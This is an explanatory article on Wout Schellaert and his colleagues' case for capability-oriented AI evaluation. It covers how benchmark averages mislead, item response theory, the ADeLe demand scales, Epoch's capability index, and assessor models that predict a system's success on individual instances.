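# Wout Schellaert and the case for capability-oriented AI evaluation

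## Why a benchmark score does not say what a system can do

Wout Schellaert is a computer scientist who works on AI evaluation, which tests what AI systems can do and where they fail. He studied at Ghent University, then went to the Universitat Politècnica de València for a doctorate on anticipating AI capabilities, in José Hernández-Orallo's group. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge lists him as a collaborator on its RECOG-AI, AnimalAI and Kinds of Intelligence projects. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Wout Schellaert*, he describes his research question as how to anticipate how well AI systems will perform on new problems, or on new instances of those problems. He has since published from the EU AI Office, the European Commission body responsible for general-purpose AI models. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) lists him among those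 from the Office who wrote a paper, in a personal capacity, on how much testing it is proportionate to demand.

Most AI evaluation uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, and most benchmark results reach the public as a single average. Schellaert and his colleagues think an evaluation should let people predict how a system will do on a new problem. They think an average is bad for this because a score depends on the test as much as on the system.

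### Performance and capability

An *instance* is a single problem in a test or task, such as a maze, an exam question or a photograph to label. *Performance* is how well a system did on a particular set of instances. A *capability* (or ability) is a property of the system that helps explain which instances the system solves. Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from results. The *demand* of an instance is how much of a given capability it requires.

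In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) uses mazes to compare two styles of evaluation. Performance-oriented evaluation reports the share of a batch of mazes that an agent solved. Capability-oriented evaluation relates the results to the demands of each maze, and might report the largest maze the agent can reliably solve. Adding fifty tiny mazes to the batch would raise the share solved but wouldn't change the largest reliably solved size, because tiny mazes provide no information about where the agent begins to fail.

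In Burden's notation, ψ(π, μ) is the expected result of system π on instance μ, and p(μ) is the probability that instance μ appears in the test. The benchmark score is the sum of p(μ) × ψ(π, μ) over all instances. It therefore combines the system's results, ψ, with the test builder's choice of p, and readers cannot separate the two from the published number.

Schellaert did not introduce the named contrast, which Burden traces to earlier papers by members of the group. Burden also notes that Hernández-Orallo was already writing about "ability-oriented" evaluation in 2017. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest early statement of the contrast, and its six authors include Hernández-Orallo but not Schellaert.

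### How the mix of instances moves a score

Suppose a hypothetical system solves 90% of easy instances and 10% of hard ones. On a test where 80% of the instances are easy, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74%. On a test where 80% are hard, it scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26%. A test designer could give the same system any score from 10% to 90% by changing the mix of easy and hard instances.

Rankings also change with the test. A second system that solves 60% of both easy and hard problems scores lower than the first on the easy test (60 to 74) and higher on the hard one (60 to 26). Which system is better depends on the intended use, and a buyer who sees only one of the two leaderboards can't tell that the order could reverse.

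*Not a Number* describes two self-driving cars with similar success rates. One drives almost perfectly when visibility is good but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with most weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. An operator can keep the first car in the garage on foggy days but has no equivalent precaution for the second.

Real scores have the same gap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this gives no informed estimate of success on any single item, even to someone who knows that one item is very easy and another very hard. Anyone would bet on the easy one, of course, but the 79.8% is no help in deciding how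 far apart to set the odds. The average also carries over poorly to other mathematics benchmarks. (Schellaert is not an author of this paper either. It introduces ADeLe, the group's method of rating instances by their demands.)

An average can also hide a difference between two systems, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in a format where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the research organisation that made the test, later ran both models in a harder format where the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The first format may have been too easy to show the difference.

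Since averages mislead, *Not a Number* tested whether information about individual instances predicts performance better. It used results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which AI agents faced tasks adapted from research on animal cognition. The study covered 68 agents and 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent has to reach a reward in an open arena. Each task was annotated for features that ought to matter (the reward's size, its distance, and whether it lay in front of the agent or behind) and for some that ought not to, such as the reward's colour. The study then held back a quarter of the results and tried to predict them.

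Predictions that assumed each agent would continue at its average rate were wrong 33.6% of the time. A model that used the agent's identity and all the features was wrong 19.7% of the time. With only the three relevant features, the error was 20.6%, so those three accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

That is a big improvement for three hand-coded features, but the setting was about as favorable as possible, since the held-back results came from the same competition and the tasks were very simple. Even so, coverage was patchy, with most rewards at middling distances and none in some ranges.

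### Where Schellaert's own papers put the weight

The argument so far has two steps, and an evaluator can take the first without the second. The first is to look at results instance by instance instead of averaging them. The second is to explain those results by the system's level of some capability.

In their papers, Schellaert and his colleagues argue strongly for the first step, and for prediction as its purpose, but they are more doubtful about the second. In *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, a paper on forecasting the scores of larger models, Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024) remark that it is hard to isolate a single capability in a benchmark, "if that even makes sense" for language models. They propose collecting instance-level results and training a predictor on them, which requires no agreement about what the capabilities are.

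"The largest maze it can reliably solve" is a meaningful measure only if success falls off as mazes grow, so *Not a Number* looks for features that make failure steadily more likely as they increase. Some systems may not fail in such an orderly way. Burden imagines a version of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is "good at chess". No single capability level describes such a system, though a predictor with enough instance-level data might still learn which opponents it is likely to lose to.

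Burden defends capabilities by arguing that science includes many things nobody observes directly, such as gravity, and that such constructs are justified if they are valid. One kind of validity Burden singles out is whether the construct predicts future scores. That brings the two positions fairly close together, since a capability that predicts nothing would be of no use to either. It also means that both need the same data, which hardly anyone was publishing in 2023.

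### What the 2023 *Science* paper asked for

In 2023, Burnell, Schellaert and fourteen colleagues published *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*. Their two main requests were that researchers break results down by the features of the instances that affect performance, and that they publish every system's result on every instance, along with the information about each instance that others would need to analyse it. They also wanted benchmarks that vary those features systematically, since no breakdown can cover conditions that the test left out.

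Their leading example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If it were tested only on lighter-skinned faces, its accuracy would rise, though the system would be no better at classifying faces.

Averaging across tasks creates another problem. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, gave sports understanding the same weight in its overall score as causal reasoning, which seems unlikely to have been a deliberate choice. Hernández-Orallo, one of its many co-authors, notes on his web page that BIG-bench measures only performance, although its title refers to capabilities.

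Instance-level results also show when a system succeeds for the wrong reason. Burnell and colleagues cite an image classifier that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses but relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the image's source. In breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had caught. This matters to a hospital choosing between the AI system and radiologists because it suggests using both.

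Researchers had not already published such data partly because nobody rewarded them for it. The authors blame a research culture built around beating the previous best score, tight page limits at conferences, and the fear that others would find flaws in a system or publish the follow-up first. They cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

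They also admit that annotating instances is laborious, and that slicing a dataset finely produces small groups, some of which will look bad by chance if there are enough of them. Analysts should therefore choose the important features in advance where they can and correct for the number of comparisons. Publishing the raw results, the other half of the proposal, takes less work and is useful even if nobody has annotated anything, because other researchers can add the features later.

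Melanie Mitchell, one of the authors, said in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* that new publication norms would not be enough, because so much AI development happens in industry. She suggested that the next step might be regulatory approval like that for medical products.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Mitchell's caution has held up well. Reed and colleagues examined how chemical and biological risk tests were described in three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included an example question. Some secrecy is reasonable because the questions can concern weapons, but a developer can redact an example and still show what kind of test it was. Reed and colleagues used a checklist called STREAM, whose 28 criteria include the threat a test addresses,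 the grading of answers and the comparison with human experts. The checklist requires one example question with a response but not the result on every question, so a company could meet it in full without releasing any instance-level results beyond that example.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited about 102,000 published results and checked only whether the reports included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In paired reports, outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of these fields, while developers had filled in none.

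Unreported settings can change a benchmark score. The model LLaMA 65B has two published scores on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the software that ran the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for a shared format for evaluation results. The project has built one, with a public repository that covers 22,235 models. The format can also hold instance-level results, and *Every Eval Ever* cites the 2023 *Science* paper as a reason to include them. But they are optional, and the paper still describes such data as "rare".

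*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release item-level data by default, because they produce it every time they run a benchmark and then routinely discard it once they have the average. The paper comes with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, and gives a good example of what an average can conceal. One task in the bAbI benchmark tests simple deduction with questions about which animal another animal fears. When the authors grouped its 1,000 items by how models' results on them varied together, the groups matched the correct answers, with "wolf" items in one group and "sheep" items in another. The models apparently differed partly in their leaning towards particular animals, which the average could not show.

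One objection to releasing everything is that test questions will leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test. The paper answers that evaluators can hold some items back or publish after a delay, and that open records make leaks easier to detect. This seems right for ordinary benchmarks but is less convincing for tests of dangerous knowledge, where a delay only postpones the problem. The other objection is that releasing everything takes extra work. The reply to this is stronger, because the model has already produced its answers and nobody has to run the test again.

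The 2018 figure of 4% can't be compared directly with the results of later audits, because they count different things. The infrastructure has clearly improved, but the habits of the companies whose models matter most have changed much less.

### When a plain score is enough

Averages are still useful. They are easy to compute, need no annotation, and can be compared at a glance, which is why Burnell and colleagues call their use "understandable". Burden accepts that a system that scores 80% on a test is probably better than one that scores 50% on it. Schellaert and colleagues allow that heavy summarising is sensible when data are scarce or when people need to be able to interpret the result.

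*Not a Number* also contains some evidence in favor of the plain success rate. The paper reports a capability measure for each of the 68 agents, calculated by sorting the tasks into cells according to their features and averaging over the cells, so that every cell counted equally, however many tasks it held. This measure correlated with the plain success rate at 0.96, so the extra work made very little difference to ranking those agents on that test. As the paper points out, the two measures would diverge if the mix of tasks changed, but the plain success rate is adequate for ranking the agents as long as the mix stays the same.

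When a test matches how a system will be used, the average score is a good estimate of how often the system will succeed. A company that tests a support chatbot on a random sample of last month's tickets can estimate what share of next month's tickets it will handle, provided customers keep asking the same sorts of questions. But the average doesn't show which tickets the chatbot will get wrong, and the company will want to know that if some mistakes are far more serious than others.

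## How to infer a capability from test results

To find out which tickets its chatbot will get wrong, the company has to relate the results to some property of the tickets, such as how hard they are. Psychologists have long done this with human test-takers. Their standard tool is item response theory (IRT), a family of models in which the chance of success depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. ("Item" is their word for an instance.)

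### Item response theory

The two-parameter version of IRT gives the probability that a system solves an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the system has a 50% chance of succeeding on the item. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty.

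Suppose a system has ability 1.5 and an item has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. Then a(θ − b) is 2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. A weaker system with ability −0.5 has a 12% chance. If the item's discrimination were only 0.5, the two chances would be 62% and 38%, and the item would be much less useful for telling the systems apart.

A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination, and a three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success for items that people can guess. For all these models, the evaluator needs only a table of which systems solved which items, because the fitting procedure estimates abilities and difficulties together. Every estimate therefore depends on which systems and items are in the table.

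### Why the group objects to population-dependent measures

Zhou and colleagues object that all the parameters may change when the systems or the items change. Part of this change only reflects where zero is set on the scale. The formula uses the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction the same, and someone has to choose where zero is. If zero is the average of the tested systems, then adding stronger systems lowers the estimated ability of an old one, even if its answers stay the same. An evaluator can fix this by holding the difficulty of some reference items fixed.

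The standard defence of IRT, given in the glossary of the statistics package Stata, is that if the IRT model fits the population exactly, the item parameters are the same whichever sample the evaluator uses, apart from sampling error. The objection therefore matters most when the model fits badly. A bad fit seems likely with AI, since one generation of AI systems may fail an item because of its arithmetic and the next because of its wording, and no single difficulty value describes the item for both.

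Factor analysis has a similar problem. It looks for a small number of underlying factors that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together across systems. A 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, found three factors in language models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A study by David Ilić found only one. The ADeLe Team explains that the choice of models could cause this difference. If every model of a generation has a capability, or every model lacks it, that capability explains none of the variation in scores, so it doesn't appear as a factor.

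This is a good reason not to treat the number of factors as the number of capabilities. It doesn't prove that the mix of models caused this particular disagreement, because the ADeLe Team also blames narrow sets of benchmarks. The two counts may also be compatible, since psychologists often describe human abilities as a hierarchy, with one general factor above several narrower ones.

### Epoch AI's single scale

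The research organisation Epoch AI uses IRT to put models on one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 41 benchmarks and treats whole benchmarks rather than single questions as the items. Epoch works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them. A model scores higher on the index if it does better on harder benchmarks.

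It makes sense for Epoch to want a single scale, because a chain of overlapping benchmarks can compare models released several years apart, which no single benchmark can do. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which means the best models get close to full marks and the test stops distinguishing them. Epoch also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value back into an expected score.

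A model's index score can change. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. New results for Fable itself could explain the change, so this isn't clear evidence of population dependence. But the change is as large as the lead OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had over Fable in Lee's comparison, where Astra scored 166.

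The other complaint about the index is that it has only one dimension. Astra led overall in Lee's comparison but trailed Fable on software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics and software, so it evidently accepts that a single score omits some information.

The index also leaves out differences in how models perform on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

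A gap this large is a serious warning to anyone choosing a model for office work by its index score, but it comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of eleven tasks, two models with similar index scores, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and her co-authors suggest several reasons why benchmark scores and performance at work differ, including that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the test.

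### Measurement layouts

An evaluator can avoid depending on a population by deciding in advance what each instance demands. Burden and co-authors, including Hernández-Orallo but not Schellaert, did this in the 2023 paper *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. Experts write a model, which the group calls a measurement layout, of how an instance's demands and a system's capabilities combine to produce success or failure. In a navigation task, for example, the layout might compare the distance to a reward with the agent's ability to navigate, and the reward's size with the agent's ability to see.

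Bayesian inference then estimates each capability from the results. It starts with a range of possible levels for each capability and gives more weight to the levels that would have made the observed results likely. The evaluator gets a range of plausible levels instead of a single number, and can use the same layout to predict the result on a new instance.

The drawback, as Zhou and colleagues point out, is that experts have to build the cognitive model and annotate the test items. They have to repeat this work for each new domain, which is manageable for mazes but not for everything people ask a chatbot.

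### How ADeLe estimates abilities

ADeLe, which is not Schellaert's work, also starts from the demands of each instance, but has a language model do most of the annotation.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, or how unlikely the problem is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. The rubrics include volume because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, even though it needs no more mathematical skill. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

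Each rubric runs from level 0, no demand, to level 5+, very high. On most knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the scales comparable, the authors aimed to set the levels so that about one person in 10^(level − 1) would succeed, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

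The test set, or battery, contains 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The authors started with 21,996 instances and removed those that looked ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, and those on which two AI graders disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated each instance on each rubric with a whole-number level, which produced 289,944 ratings.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors annotated a sample of 900 instances, 50 for each rubric. Three people rated each instance, and they discussed large disagreements and settled small ones by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and the lowest figure for any rubric was 0.75. Before the discussion, the human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83. So GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as their authors do, but outsiders might apply them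 differently.

Most instances require several abilities at once, so the next step is to separate the demands. For each level of a given demand, ADeLe keeps only the instances in which no other demand has a higher level. For example, one medical question in the battery has level 2 for identifying relevant information but level 5 for applied-science knowledge. ADeLe excludes this question when estimating a model's ability to identify relevant information, because a model could easily fail it for lack of medical knowledge.

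ADeLe then calculates the model's success rate at each level and fits a falling logistic curve, like the one in IRT but with demand on the horizontal axis. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. (In practice, ADeLe uses the area under the curve, which is never negative and is almost the same number when the curve starts near 100%.) An ability of 4 means that the model solves about half of the instances at level 4 and a larger share of those at lower levels.

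Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, estimated from 3,785 instances, of which it solved 62%. Zhou and colleagues imagine repeating the 699 hardest instances 500 times each. These are at level 5, so nearly the whole test would then be at that level, and accuracy would fall below 40%. But the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same and the fit gives levels equal weight however many instances they contain, except for levels with fewer than 100.

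This clearly shows how ability differs from performance, but the result is just arithmetic because the added questions are copies of old ones. New level-5 questions could be harder in ways the rubrics miss, which would change the estimate. A well-fitting IRT model would also keep its ability estimate when the mix of questions changed. ADeLe's real advantage over IRT is that it estimates one model's abilities without any other model's results.

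The authors applied the method to 15 models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better on logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information. They also did better at modelling other minds, which surprised the authors, though this was tested on only about 300 instances.

### What 14 benchmarks measure

The same ratings can show whether a benchmark tests what its designers say it does. Zhou and colleagues look for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if it doesn't cover a good range of levels of the demand it claims to measure, and it lacks specificity if it also varies in demands it doesn't claim to measure.

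The ADeLe Team reports this check for 14 benchmarks, with a validity percentage for each. The percentages match the number of dimensions that a benchmark measures and is claimed to measure, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. SciBench, a test of scientific problem-solving, has five dimensions that meet at least one condition and two that meet both, so it gets 40%, the highest figure. Omni-Math gets 33%, ChemLLMBench 25%, and MMLU-Pro and LiveBench's mathematics test 17% each. The other nine get 0%, including the law-school admission test LSAT and a LiveBench test called "Reasoning".

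A benchmark made up entirely of very hard logic questions could get 0% even if the questions were good, because it wouldn't cover a range of logical demand. The percentage also falls whenever a test needs an ability that its designers didn't list, and some of these abilities are hard to avoid. Omni-Math's olympiad problems probably do require abstraction, and few mathematicians would count that as a fault. The check is more useful for comparing tests that share a label. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

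### When an instance makes several demands

Keeping only the instances in which one demand is highest doesn't fully isolate it. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis on the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's blog, gives the example of a question at level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. A model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science would probably fail because it doesn't know the natural science. ADeLe would count the failure against the model's formal science, even though it is strong there, and would leave the question out of its natural-science estimate.

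The method also treats a question at level 5 on one scale and level 2 on the rest like a question at level 5 on every scale, although the second is surely harder. And one ability can sometimes replace another. For example, a model might calculate the distance between two villages from a set of documents, or it might already know it.

These problems get worse when demands usually occur together, as they do in this battery. The scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two other scales. Zhou and colleagues accept that their estimates depend on such correlations, but they attribute the correlations to the benchmarks they used, not to the abilities themselves, and reply that test designers could write items that isolate each demand better. That is reasonable for abstraction and logic, which a designer can vary separately with some effort, but new items would only improve a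 future battery, not correct the current estimates.

### Abilities above level 5

The battery has no instances rated above level 5, yet ADeLe assigns some models abilities well above 5. If a model solves 80% of the instances at level 5, its curve must cross 50% beyond the data. With a slope of 1 it would cross at about 6.4, and with a slope of 0.5 at about 7.8. The results at lower levels do little to fix the slope, because a strong model solves nearly everything there.

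Zhou and colleagues make the curve come down by adding an artificial data point, an anchor, that sets success to zero at level 20. The anchor carries half the total weight in the fit. It's reasonable to assume that every model fails at some point, but nobody has measured anything at level 20. If a model solved 90% of the instances at every level, its results alone would give a flat line with no crossing, and its estimated ability would depend almost entirely on the anchor.

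One proposal is to add new, harder questions and a second rubric that would re-rate the hardest instances from 5 to 10+. These are needed now. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found that, across 21 models, at least one had passed level 5 on every group of dimensions it examined, and the strongest models of late 2026 are well beyond those in the original study. The first version of ADeLe also tests only text, without tools, so it could not have explained the gap between Fable and Astra on Epoch's office tasks.

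### Human categories and machine abilities

ADeLe's categories come partly from research on people, and its levels refer to the share of people who would succeed. A machine's abilities may divide up differently. Problems that few people can solve may be easy for a language model, and some that most people can solve are hard for one. The ADeLe Team left out some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, because they reveal little about AI systems, and also drew on research into animals and machines. The team adds that the initial choice of categories matters fairly little as long as evaluators test whether the categories predict results. ADeLe's categories do predict them with some success.

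Accurate predictions are good evidence that a scale is useful, but weaker evidence that it measures the capability it is named after. A scale called "critical thinking" could predict failures well because it tracks the length of the question. To justify the name, an evaluator would have to vary how much critical thinking the questions require while holding their length constant, and see whether success still changed.

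The 18 numbers in a profile are inferred from test results, so they don't by themselves show that each ability is a component inside the model. Zhou and colleagues say that their method gives causal explanations. On their account, if an instance demands level 4 of some ability and the model has only level 2, the shortage explains the failure. But the evaluator inferred the level 2 from failures on similar instances, so this explanation alone comes close to saying that the model fails because it tends to fail. It becomes informative if it passes Burden's test of validity, which is whether the same number also predicts results on tasks that weren't used to estimate it.

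Others want evaluators to first define what it means to have a capability. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of capability, and should state it before choosing an estimation method. Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer such a theory in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and they define what trying means for a language model.

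ADeLe meets part of this demand, since it explicitly defines ability as the level at which success reaches 50%, but it has no separate test of whether a model attempted the task. Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, two older OpenAI models, often repeated the question instead of answering it. ADeLe counts this as failure and gives them low ability scores. Those scores are right for someone deciding whether to use the models as they are, but may be too low for someone worried about what further training could reveal.

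Jo and Wilson are particularly concerned about small changes to a question's wording that turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. ADeLe would usually give both wordings the same demand levels, so the abilities it measures can't explain why a model answers only one of them correctly.

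## How to predict success on a new instance

An evaluator who only needs to predict whether a model will answer the next question correctly can train a second model on the first one's test results, without measuring the first model's abilities. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) proposed this second model, which they called an *assessor*, in *Training on the Test Set*. It estimates R̂(r | π, μ), the probability that system π gets result r on instance μ. The "training" in the title refers to the assessor, not the system under test. The authors want every deployed AI system to have its own assessor.

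### How an assessor works

Schellaert and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2024 paper on scaling. The evaluator collects records that each contain a description of a system, an instance, and the system's score on that instance. The description might give the system's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training data, or the training method. The evaluator then trains an ordinary machine-learning model to predict the score from the description and the instance. Given a new instance, this model estimates the chance of success without running the system.

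If the evaluator wants an overall figure, they aggregate the predictions last. Suppose the company with the support chatbot gives its assessor three tickets, and it predicts success chances of 95%, 85% and 30%. The company can expect the chatbot to handle about 70% of such tickets, and it also knows to give the third one to a person. If customers start asking different questions, the company can run the assessor on the new tickets and average again.

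The formula in the scaling paper averages the most likely score on each instance. This can be badly wrong when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If a system has a 60% chance of success on each of 100 questions, success is the most likely result on each, so the formula predicts a score of 100%. Averaging the probabilities gives 60%.

### How to score the predictions

The usual measure of how well an assessor separates successes from failures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen instance that the system got right than to a randomly chosen instance that it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

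AUROC ignores the size of the predictions. An assessor that predicted 3% for every success and 2% for every failure would get a perfect AUROC, but its percentages would be useless as estimates of the chance of success. Expected calibration error measures how well the percentages match actual success rates. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of instances the system solved. If the average prediction is 65% and the system solved 55%, the gap is 0.10. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of instances in each bin.

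An assessor needs to do well on both calibration and AUROC. Zhou and colleagues point out that an assessor that always predicts a system's average accuracy will be well calibrated on familiar data but have an AUROC of 0.5.

### Assessors and a system's own confidence

Language models assign probabilities to their own answers, and users can treat these as a measure of confidence. But users can get this measure only after running the model, and only if they have access to the probabilities. An assessor can predict success without the answer or the probabilities.

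*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, including Schellaert, 2022) compared the two approaches on reformatting data, such as converting dates written in many styles into one. The study used about 232,000 results from four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and from a set of Google models. The assessor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its inputs were the language model's size and type, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and simple facts about the text, such as whether it began with a digit. All the results for a given question went into either the training data or the test data, so the assessor couldn't base its prediction on how another model had done on the same question.

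The assessor's AUROC was 0.916, against 0.929 for GPT-3's own confidence. The paper calls the two comparable, which is fair for ranking, especially as the assessor is much cheaper to run. But the assessor's predicted probabilities were worse, with poor calibration contributing 0.024 to its error, against 0.005 for GPT-3. The AUROC gap was also widest for the largest version of GPT-3 (0.917 against 0.944), where avoiding a wasted run saves the most money.

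Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo then tested assessors on more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, in *Analysing the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). According to Zhou and colleagues, these assessors predicted success better than the models' own confidence did, and the models stayed predictable across different sizes. This result is stronger than the one from 2022 and covers many more kinds of task. But Zhou and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that assessors predict poorly *out of distribution*, meaning on tasks or benchmarks that weren't in the data used to build them.

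*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) gives two other reasons to prefer a separate assessor: training a model on human feedback can make its confidence less reliable, and a model can't manipulate an assessor that never reads its answers. The distinction between a model and its assessor isn't completely sharp, though, because a 2022 study described in the paper trained language models to predict their own success before answering. This worked reasonably well but, again, less well on new tasks.

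### Forecasting larger systems

An assessor can also make predictions about a system that nobody has built yet, which can't provide confidence estimates of its own. Developers usually forecast the performance of such systems with scaling laws, curves that relate average performance to the size of a model or its training data. Schellaert and colleagues argue that these averages leave out information needed for the forecast.

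They demonstrate this with invented data for ten systems of increasing size and 1,000 instances in two groups. Scores rise with size in both groups, but at different rates. As an illustration, they suggest a model that classifies the sentiment of texts in standard English and in African-American Vernacular English. They fit a curve to the average scores of the seven smallest systems, and train a small neural network on the same systems' scores for each instance. They then use both to predict the scores of the three largest systems.

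The curve can give a wrong prediction, as in this made-up example. Suppose the groups are the same size, and each step up in system size adds 14 points to the score on the first group and 4 points to the score on the second. The seventh system scores 98% and 28%, for an average of 63%. The average has risen by 9 points at every step, so extending that trend in a straight line gives 90% for the tenth system. But the score on the first group can't go above 100%, and the score on the second will have reached only 40%, so the true average will be 70%.

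In the paper's example, the curve through the averages keeps rising in nearly a straight line, while the neural network correctly predicts that the first group levels off and the second keeps improving. The authors call the example "exaggerated and idealistic". The network received a group label for each instance, and its outputs could not go above 1, so the setup gave it part of the right answer. Real benchmarks lack such labels, and the groups are rarely so distinct.

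Averages can be easier to forecast than this example suggests. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* looked at 36 model sizes across five orders of magnitude of computing power. It found that overall performance followed a fairly smooth S-curve and was moderately predictable. An S-curve levels off, unlike the curve in the synthetic example, so it is a harder baseline for the instance-level method to beat.

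Schellaert and colleagues expect a well-designed assessor to at least match scaling laws, because it has all the information they use and more. That seems plausible with plenty of data, but a flexible model can also use the extra information to fit noise. The researchers accept that extrapolation remains hard, especially when a trend has not yet started to bend, and say any forecast from their method should be treated as a rough estimate.

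### Accepting instances at a tolerated error rate

PredictaBoard, a benchmark whose last-named author is Schellaert, scores a language model and its assessor as a pair. The assessor can't be judged alone, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. PredictaBoard therefore measures how many instances the pair can accept while keeping the model's error rate on them below a chosen limit. The operator accepts every instance for which the assessor predicts a chance of success above some threshold, and raises the threshold until the error rate among the accepted instances is low enough.

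Suppose an operator can tolerate errors on at most 5% of the instances it accepts. One system is right on 80 of 100 instances, and its assessor predicts all 20 failures, so the operator can use the system on the other 80 without errors. A second system is right on 90, but nobody can predict which 10 it will get wrong. Whichever instances the operator accepts, about 10% will be wrong, so it can't use this system at all.

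At a tolerance of 10%, the second system can be used on all 100 instances and the first on at most 88. So the better choice depends on how serious errors are, not on accuracy alone.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried this with 41 language models, the best of which was a version of GPT-4o with 75% accuracy. They trained simple assessors on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. For each model, they combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three kinds of classifier to make 12 assessors, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor in total.

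Most assessors were only slightly better or worse than chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The leading pairs could accept a good share of instances at a tolerated error rate of 20%, but this share fell sharply at 10% and 5%. Below 5%, it was close to zero for every pair. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, as in the invented example.

PredictaBoard then applied the same assessors, without retraining them, to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench. The pairs could accept fewer instances, and different pairs did best. An operator who chose a pair by its results on familiar questions might therefore choose badly for new ones. Even the results on familiar questions may be a little optimistic, because PredictaBoard finds the right threshold from the same results it uses to count the accepted instances, whereas an operator has to set the threshold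 beforehand.

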